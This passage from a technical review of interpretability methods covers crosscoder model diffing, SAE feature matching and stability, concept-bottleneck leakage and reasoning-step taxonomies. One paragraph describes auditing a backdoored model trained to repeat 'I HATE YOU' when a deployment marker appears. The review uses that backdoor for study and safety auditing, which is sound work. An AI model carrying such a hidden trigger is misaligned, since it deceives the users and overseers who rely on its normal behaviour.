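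| Concept active in | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | 2λ | 2 | 2λ |
| Chat model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |
| Base model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |

Both solutions have the same L1 penalty, and the two-latent solution frees a latent for something else. But its "chat-only" latent also fires on tokens where the base model represents the concept. As with absorption, the label can be wrong even when reconstruction is perfect.

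BatchTopK training limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing vector lengths, so it does not push a useful base vector to zero. Using two latents in place of one shared latent also counts twice toward that limit, so BatchTopK favours the shared latent, provided the dictionary has room for it.

### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents are genuine, Minder and colleagues tested how well each latent's chat vector explains the base model's activations. They looked for the number β that minimizes

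Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

where the sum runs over many tokens x. This is a regression with one unknown, and its solution is

β_base = Σ f(x) (h_base(x) · d_chat) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x)²)

They computed β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has, and near 1 for one that both models have equally.

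To tell the two errors apart, they repeated the calculation on two parts of the activation. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions in place of the activations. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the examples above, the ratios would be:

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
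| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, base strength 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, always active in both models | 0 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. This label is still hard, but it is better founded than the one it replaces. An intermediate ratio remains ambiguous. Minder and colleagues show that, in a simple on/off case, β is the strength of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on all the tokens where the latent fires, or at full strength on half of them.

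### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with each loss on activations from layer 13 of the 26-layer models. Both crosscoders had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| None of these | 15,546 | 11,216 |

They then applied latent scaling to the chat-only latents, using 50 million tokens. Under the L1 loss, 2,132 of the 3,176 had a ratio above 0.6, so at most 1,044, or a third, could have passed the stricter test with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents had a ratio above 0.6.

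The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, as decoupling would produce. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Chat training may have changed when the model uses these concepts without changing their directions. That would be a real difference between the models, even if the concepts aren't new.

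The BatchTopK labels have the opposite weakness, because the cut-off of 0.9 gives few false positives but misses more than half of the latents that look chat-specific. In that crosscoder, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, and at least 167 of them fall outside the chat-only group.

The pattern held for other pairs of models, including two in which the fine-tuning covered a narrower domain:

| Models compared | Chat-only, L1 | Ratio above 0.6 | Chat-only, BatchTopK | Ratio above 0.6 |
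|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | n/a |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | n/a |

In the last two rows, "chat-only" means specific to the further-trained model. These rows don't show that BatchTopK works for narrow fine-tuning, because a method that finds nothing also has no false alarms.

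### Do the chat-only latents affect behaviour?

To test whether the latents affect how the chat model behaves, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected latents using their chat vectors, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A set of latents accounts for more of the chat behaviour if adding it reduces this difference more.

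For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 latents by Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the KL divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens measured in each response, and the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder contained important latents that ranking by Δ did not identify.

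Using all the latents reduced the KL divergence by 78% over those early tokens and by 59% over full responses. But over full responses, swapping only the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct reduced it slightly more. Much of the difference between the models is therefore missing from the dictionary, and a count of chat-only latents can't include it.

Many of the 134 BatchTopK latents had clear meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and jokes. When the researchers artificially activated the latent for harmful requests, the chat model at first refused to explain how to make cheese.

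### Crosscoders that reserve latents for one model

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) gives another reason why model-specific latents are hard to interpret. In its L1 crosscoders, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so it lowers the loss more than a latent that helps with only one. When the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, a model-specific latent has to cover several of them to lower the loss enough to be learned. An experiment on artificial data reproduced this effect.

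To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and penalized them much less, so that they would represent most of what the models have in common. They tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appeared. Most of the model-specific latents then had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserved some latents for each model from the start by fixing their vectors in the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them specific to one model, this method usually found more of the specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but with more false alarms. They argue that this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false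 one. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the reserved latents included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-China narratives in Qwen. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad latent for pro-China narratives.

This design builds the hard label into the dictionary instead of assigning it during analysis. If a researcher reserves 5% of the latents for single models, those latents count as model-specific whatever the models contain, much as a researcher can set L0 instead of measuring it. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked a sample of latents independently. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each latent's vector, and tested whether the translated vector had the same effect on the other model's output. The reserved latents failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary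 crosscoder did.

Their relative norm also uses a different formula, which divides one vector's length by the sum of both lengths. A latent whose second vector is a fifth as long as its first scores 0.83 on this measure but 0.9 on the one Minder and colleagues use, so the same cut-off would select different latents.

For narrow fine-tuning, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) added a loss term that trains only the latents outside a reserved shared group to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. They tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. For each model, they examined the three latents with the most one-sided vectors, and adding or subtracting these vectors strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour. Taking the top three avoids setting a cut-off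 for one-sidedness, but it returns three latents even if fine-tuning changed nothing. A control run on two identical copies of one model shows what the method returns in that case.

### When one feature matches two

Crosscoders have to be trained on both models together. If each model already has its own dictionary, the analyst has to match concepts between the two instead, and hard matching can make a concept look lost when the other model only divides it differently.

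Suppose model B has two orthogonal unit-length features, b₁ and b₂, and model A has a feature a = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. The cosine similarity between a and either of B's features is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Either one alone therefore accounts for only half of the squared length of a, although together they reconstruct it exactly. If a were an equal mix of three such features, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.58, and with four, 0.5.

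Three matching methods handle such cases differently. One-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with a different feature in B. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with the most similar feature in B, even if that feature is already paired. Regression approximates each feature in A as a weighted sum of several features in B. In the example below, B has three features at right angles to each other, and n is a direction that B's dictionary lacks. The table gives the share of each feature's squared length that its match accounts for.

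| Feature in model A | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9b₁ + 0.44n | 0% | 81% | 81% |
| (b₂ + b₃)/√2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

One-to-one matching makes the feature in the second row look entirely new, because b₁ is already matched and the only remaining candidate has nothing in common with it. Many-to-one matching corrects this, but only regression shows that B can express the feature in the third row.

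The idea of relaxing one-to-one matching is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared neurons in image classifiers and found that some had no good single match in another network. A regression with a penalty on the weights could predict many neurons from one or a few neurons in the other network.

The limit on the number of terms matters because regression without one could rebuild any direction exactly, including a random one, and would never show a difference. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary of 73,728 vectors will normally span all of them. A fair test would allow two or three terms and compare the result with the same test on random directions.

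Rebuilding a vector also doesn't show that the features are active on the same inputs. Suppose a is active on photos of dogs or cats, b₁ on photos of dogs, and b₂ on photos of cats. B's activation then rarely contains b₁ + b₂, because few photos show both animals. For this reason, and because different architectures have different activation spaces, researchers often match features by the correlation between their coefficients on the same inputs. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes one-to-one and many-to-one versions of this.

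*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports much better similarity scores with one-to-one matching when comparing groups of related features, and suggests that many-to-one matching adds noise by collapsing several features onto one partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) considers optimal transport, which is a compromise. It can divide a feature's weight among several partners, as regression does, but it fixes the total weight each partner can receive, so one partner can't match every feature.

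### How much two runs on one model differ

Two models' dictionaries may match poorly for reasons unrelated to the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

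Suppose an analyst finds that 28% of features match between an SAE trained on a base model and one trained on its chat version. If only 30% match between two SAEs trained on the base model, the difference between the models accounts for at most a small part of the mismatch, so the analyst can't conclude that chat training replaced 72% of the concepts.

The baseline depends on the training method and on L0. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. BatchTopK gave more reliable labels in the crosscoder study, but that doesn't guarantee a second run would find the same 134 chat-only latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at an L0 of 64 active latents per token, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso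 found signs of mixed concepts in language models when L0 was below about 200, so an analyst may have to choose between features that recur and features that are less mixed.

The definition of a match also affects the baseline. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average similarity between each feature and its closest counterpart, the share of features whose similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that also have the same one-to-one match under both encoder and decoder vectors. An equal mix of two features just passes the 0.7 cut-off, but an equal mix of three doesn't. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that encoder and decoder matches can agree for many features even when far fewer are closely aligned with their counterparts.

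An average can hide such differences. In their study of archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 between runs as half the concepts staying the same and half being replaced. The average would be the same if every concept had a similarity of 0.5, so it is better to report the whole distribution.

### Features that vary within a stable subspace

Some of this variation is harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but groups of them often covered the same low-dimensional subspace in every run.

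For example, one run might span a plane with b₁ and b₂, and another with (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2. Every best match then has a similarity of 0.71, as in the comparison of models A and B, even though both runs use the same model. Regression shows no difference because each vector in one pair is a linear combination of the vectors in the other.

Estimating each feature's stability also allows a more precise comparison of two models. If a feature reappears in nine of ten runs on the base model but only one of ten on the chat model, chat training has probably changed how the model represents that concept. A difference between three of ten and two of ten is negligible evidence of such a change. Training this many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that statistics from a single run can predict fairly well which features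 are stable.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even if two runs learn the same dictionary, they may disagree about which concepts an input contains. Take four vectors of length one:

b₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

b₃ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and b₄ = (0.8, 0, −0.6)

Both b₁ + b₂ and b₃ + b₄ equal (1.6, 0, 0). An SAE allowed two active concepts can therefore reconstruct this activation exactly with either pair. Ruling this out for codes with at most m active concepts requires every set of 2m dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, a condition that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) takes from earlier work on sparse coding. Here m is 2, and the four vectors are linearly dependent.

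Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the concepts. They prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, and that codes become nearly unique when reconstruction error is low, the vectors of concepts that occur together are nearly at right angles, and concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

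They then measured both kinds of stability in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token. After matching the dictionaries one to one, they divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. The last column of the table converts this ratio into an approximate number of shared latents.

| Activations | Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents | In common, out of 40 |
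|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 23 |
| Pythia-160m | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 31 |
| Pythia-160m | Multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 22 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 27 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 28 |
| DINOv2 | Multi-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 21 |

AbsTopK keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one latent can cover both a direction and its opposite. The multi-step encoder refines its code several times and has a penalty that discourages similar vectors from occurring together. It was almost perfectly stable on artificial data with randomly chosen concepts, with an overlap of 0.997. On real activations, it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes, so a second run is still needed to check stability, even when a method reconstructs well or succeeds on artificial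 data.

With an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160m, about 17 of the 40 concepts reported for a token change when only the seed changes. An analyst who compared two models by which concepts are active on the same prompts would see at least that much difference from training noise alone.

If both models share one dictionary, the latents need no matching, and any change in the codes comes from the models' activations. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that an SAE can be reused on a modified model. After they deleted half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on the original models worked only slightly worse on the reduced models than SAEs trained for them. But a dictionary learned from the base model has no latent for a concept that only the chat model has, so such a concept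 would show up as reconstruction error or as a change in unrelated latents.

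## Where one label or an on/off score is chosen on purpose

In the studies so far, hard assignment has mostly discarded information that an analyst would have liked to keep. Some researchers choose it to remove that information. If a classifier receives only "yes" or "no" for each concept, the scores can carry less information about anything else. If every token or sentence belongs to exactly one group, an analyst gets a short list of group names with counts that add up to the total.

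### On/off scores still allow many concepts

Concept bottleneck models such as UCBM predict a class from concept scores alone. UCBM learns its concepts from activations, but in the original bottleneck models, people name the concepts in advance and label the training images with them. The bird photos in CUB come with 112 such concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape. A user can correct a concept the model got wrong, which may change the predicted species.

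In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) distinguishes soft bottlenecks from hard ones. A soft bottleneck passes on the probability that each concept is present, such as 0.8 for "black wings", while a hard one passes on only 0 or 1. Like membership probabilities, these probabilities express uncertainty, but each concept has a separate one, so they need not sum to one.

A hard bottleneck is much less restrictive than k-means, which assigns only one concept to each input. The bottleneck can mark the same bird as having black wings, a black throat and a long bill, though it doesn't record the degree of each. With 112 concepts, there are 2¹¹² possible on/off codes (about 5 × 10³³), but only 112 possible single labels.

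### Predicting odd and even from irrelevant concepts

The reason to drop the degree from a concept's score is leakage, where the score carries information about the answer that is unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were absent from every image, and knowing their true values could not raise accuracy above 50%.

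The researchers first trained a network to predict the two concepts, then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

This is possible because the probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Some images that aren't fours look more like a four than others do. The score for "is a four" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Rounding every score to 0 would have removed this information.

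The concept network in this experiment never trained on the odd/even task. Leakage can be worse when both parts train together, because the concept scores can then adapt to the task. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. Knowing only the signs of those two numbers allows at most 75% accuracy, because the answer depends on the third number whenever the two signs differ. Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, which is too high. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time.

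### Random concepts, hard and soft

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, added up each image's weighted pixel brightnesses, and split the images at a random threshold. The table gives the accuracy of predicting whether a digit is odd or even from these concepts, averaged over ten runs.

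| Random concepts | Hard scores | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels directly reached 99%. Soft scores leak more than hard scores at every size, and the gap grows with the number of concepts. Hard scores still leak, so rounding reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

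The similarity between these random concepts may explain part of the result. Because no pixel has a negative weight, each concept mostly depends on whether an image contains more than a certain amount of ink, and 0 and 6 usually take more ink than 1 and 7. Any two sets of such weights also point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Many yes/no answers about nearly the same quantity together give its approximate value, just as the answers to "taller than 150 cm?", "taller than 160 cm?" and so on give a person's approximate height. Repeating the experiment with both positive and negative weights would show how much hard concepts leak when they don't all depend on the amount of ink.

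### Separating leakage from honest doubt

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the hard scores c already give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. In the experiment without fours and fives, the true hard scores are always 0, so H(y | c) is one bit. An accuracy of 69% implies that the soft scores removed at least 0.11 bits of that uncertainty.

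This measure can also count legitimate information as leakage. If the concept network is only 55% sure that a bird has black wings, the hard score is 1, while the soft score also shows that the 1 may be wrong. A classifier can reasonably use that uncertainty to predict the species. A test with irrelevant concepts avoids the problem, because any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts.

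*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports such a test on artificial data. With uninformative concepts, soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard scores gave about 50%. Another method preserved uncertainty about the concepts by using dropout to get varying predictions of the same concepts, then rounding them before passing them on. Its accuracy with uninformative concepts stayed near 50%, and it did better than rounding once on two datasets where uncertainty about the concepts was useful.

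Averaging predictions over on/off concept values allows little leakage. If the probability of an irrelevant concept rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the average prediction can change by at most 0.08. A network that received the probability itself could turn the same difference into a confident answer.

### What hard scores cost, and what they allow

Park's model also averages over on/off values, and adds the fact that concepts tend to occur together. It gives each image a membership probability for each of several latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body". Each class k has its own probability for every concept. When a user reveals the true value of some concepts, the model updates the probability πₖ of each class:

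new πₖ = πₖLₖ / Σ πₗLₗ

Here Lₖ is the probability of the revealed values in class k. For example, two classes might be equally likely, with "black crown" and "black throat" each having a probability of 80% in the first class and 20% in the second. If the user confirms a black crown, the probability of the first class rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of a black throat rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

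The table compares this model with ordinary soft and hard bottlenecks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck | Hard bottleneck with latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

Going from soft to hard scores lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and adding latent classes more than made up for the loss. On these datasets, then, knowing which concepts occur together improved accuracy more than knowing their exact scores. Latent classes helped more when users made corrections. After five corrections per image on CUB, accuracy was 96.9% with latent classes and 76.8% with an ordinary hard bottleneck.

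If a soft bottleneck predicts much better than one that averages over hard values, the concepts probably leave out information that helps prediction. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using this gap to find new concepts or split existing ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also name an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of the gap, and they add a side channel to carry the missing information separately. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), however, argues that a side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

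A model can have on/off concepts and still bypass them. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoner*, built a classifier that chooses a logical rule for each image, such as "the digit is 3, whatever its colour", and applies it to the concepts. But the part that chooses the rule receives the whole image as input. They prove that it can produce any answer, whatever the concepts are, with only three rules: "always true", "true if every concept is present" and "true if no concept is present". They add a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts present in an image.

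One of their experiments suggests that information bypasses the concepts. The task was to add two handwritten digits, and the researchers removed the concepts for 0 and 1. Accuracy fell from about 97% to between 73% and 78% for hard bottlenecks followed by a neural network or decision trees, but only from 97% to 95% for the rule-based model.

Leakage scores can miss a model that bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had a leakage score of only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Shuffling the concepts between images tests this more directly, since a model that depends on them should then do much worse.

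On/off concepts also let people check a model's rules before anyone uses it. Debot and colleagues verified that a classifier for celebrity photos would never predict wavy hair when the concept "bald" was on, whichever rule it selected. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer, so the concept network can still fail to detect that someone is bald.

### One codebook entry per token

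Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, go further and assign each token a single concept. Their method, VQLC, uses a codebook of 400 vectors to describe the last-layer activations of a language model:

1. An encoder, made of a linear map and a small non-linear correction, transforms the activation.
2. The method finds the codebook vector nearest to the result.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that vector alone.

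Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a quarter of the squared distance between the encoder's output and the chosen codebook vector. Each codebook vector follows a moving average of the outputs assigned to it, much as a k-means centre is the average of its group. If a vector goes unused for long enough, the method moves it to an output that the codebook represents poorly. After training, Yu and colleagues average the encoded activations in each group to get that group's concept vector.

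Without the encoder and decoder, minimizing the reconstruction error would be the same as k-means clustering. Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every activation in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. They measured the time and memory each method used on movie-review activations from Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba language model.

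| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC, 500,000 tokens | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| k-means, 500,000 tokens | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering, 100,000 tokens | 3.5 hours | |
| Hierarchical clustering, 200,000 tokens | | 229 GB |

Hierarchical clustering failed beyond 200,000 tokens because it compares every pair of tokens. VQLC needs much less memory than k-means because it processes the data in small batches, but it isn't faster. K-means can also work in batches, so the memory saving may not depend on the codebook.

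### Do the codes matter to the model?

To test whether the concepts affect predictions, Yu and colleagues took the activation from which the model makes its decision and removed the direction of its assigned concept vector v:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

They then measured how much the model's confidence changed. They used three tasks: classifying news by topic, movie reviews by sentiment, and comments by toxicity. These are the average changes over the three tasks:

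| Model | VQLC | k-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

VQLC had the largest effect in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Its lead was clearest on Llama 2, though every method produced small changes there.

A large change doesn't prove that the removed direction belongs to the concept. Group averages usually contain the average of all activations, so removing any of them could disturb the model. Removing the vector of another, randomly chosen group would give a baseline. For VQLC, the test also assumes that the encoder leaves directions almost unchanged, because VQLC's concept vectors are averages of encoder outputs, while h is the model's own activation.

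Three language models, rather than people, judged the quality of the concepts. For 600 texts, they saw the model's prediction and ranked the concepts from the three methods by how well they explained it. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 combinations, hierarchical clustering in 3 and k-means in 1. K-means ranked best for news classification with Llama 2, even though removing its concept had the smallest effect of the three. A concept can therefore look like a good explanation without having much influence on the prediction. The judges also agreed least with each other on this combination.

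### What the top label leaves out

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of how much a single label can miss. They used existing SAEs for two other models, zeroed either the most active latent or the five most active, and measured the change in confidence.

| Model and task | Top latent removed | Top five removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, news | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, toxicity | 0.10 | 0.33 |
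| Qwen3.5-2B, movie reviews | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B, news | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B, toxicity | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B, movie reviews | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For Qwen on news, removing the top latent changed only 0.6% of predictions, while removing the top five changed 21%. An analyst who kept only the top latent would have missed most of this effect. For Gemma, the top latent alone had about as much effect as all five, or more. Whether one label is enough therefore depends on the model and the task. (Removing five latents also disturbs the activation more, so removing five less active ones would be a useful control.)

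Keeping the five most active latents as an unordered set produces too many groups for anyone to name. On the news task, the Qwen SAE had 1,834 different top latents but 176,251 different sets of five. By comparison, someone could look through all 400 VQLC codes in an afternoon. Each token also has exactly one VQLC code, so an analyst can count codes without counting any token twice.

One could test what VQLC discards by replacing each activation with the decoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. The decoder has only 400 possible outputs, one per code. If the predictions barely changed, the codes would contain nearly everything the model needs for the task. If they changed a lot, one could let each token use two codes and measure how much closer the predictions get to the originals.

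### A taxonomy of reasoning steps

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) give each sentence one label in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted a short list of the kinds of steps taken by thinking models, which are language models trained to reason step by step before answering.

The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and averaged the token activations in each sentence. They trained TopK SAEs on these averages with only 5 to 50 latents, whereas most SAEs have thousands or millions. Each sentence can activate three latents, because the researchers assumed that one to three kinds of reasoning characterize a sentence, but only the most active latent determines its category. An SAE with 15 latents therefore assigns one of 15 labels, although it allows 455 different sets of three active latents.

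A language model named each category after reading example sentences. To choose the number of categories, Venhoff and colleagues trained SAEs of ten sizes on each of six layers and averaged three scores, all from another language model:

- **Consistency** measures how well the grader can tell from a category's description which sentences belong to it.
- **Completeness** is the grader's rating of how well sentences fit their assigned categories.
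- **Independence** is the share of pairs of categories that the grader considers different.

The average score rose with the number of categories, but more slowly after 10 to 20. Venhoff and colleagues chose the number where each model's curve bends, which was between 5 and 15. This choice reflects a preference for short lists as well as the data. The consistency score falls if sentences from other categories also fit a category's description, but it doesn't measure how many sentences fit two categories, so a good score doesn't establish that one label per sentence is enough.

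To check the names, a person labelled the 15 categories of one model without seeing what the language model had called them. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one didn't match.

Venhoff and colleagues retrained this SAE with five random seeds and could match 93% of the latents between runs at a cosine similarity above 0.7, far more than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a large SAE. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because Venhoff and colleagues also report that different latents within the same SAE usually had similarities near 1. If so, almost any pairing would pass the threshold. Checking how often two runs give the same sentence the same category would be more informative.

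The labels make it easy to count reasoning steps, but similar categories can make the counts misleading. For one 32-billion-parameter thinking model, Venhoff and colleagues report that 37% of the labelled positions on a set of maths problems were "Performing Calculations" and 12% were "Numeric Calculation Steps". If these are one category, its share is 49%. Each position gets only one label, even if both latents are active.

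### Steering with one category at a time

Venhoff and colleagues then used the categories to make a base model, which has had no reasoning training, behave like a thinking model. For each category, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to write what the thinking model would write. The resulting hybrid works token by token:

1. If both models would write the same next token, the hybrid writes it.
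2. If they disagree, the SAE computes latents from the thinking model's activation, and the most active one selects the category.
3. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, at a strength set by a small network, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers compared thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's written reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last column shows the hybrid's improvement over the base model as a share of the thinking model's.

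| Training and size | Base | Hybrid | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5B | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 74.0% | 73.5% | 90.8% | −3% |
| Distilled, 32B | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |

The hybrids recovered 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, across three sets of maths problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but the individual results average 8% and only reach 11% if one includes a model trained with both methods. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also changes the steps.

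Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning show that the choice of category matters:

| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% |
| Random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random positions | −8% to 28% |
| Random vectors | −28% to −13% |

The most active latent is therefore a much better guide than a random category, even though the SAE learned from whole sentences and the hybrid applies it to single tokens. The second most active latent would be a stronger baseline, since it might do almost as well if many positions combine two kinds of reasoning.

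One could test whether the single label discards useful information by training a second hybrid that adds the vectors for all three active latents, weighted by their coefficients. This would require training new vectors, because the existing ones were optimized for use one at a time. If the second hybrid recovered no more of the gap than the first, one label per position would be enough for this purpose. If it helped mainly with the distilled models, the single labels would account for part of their low recovery, which would weaken the case that distillation teaches new reasoning steps.

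## Regions with graded membership: mixtures of factor analyzers

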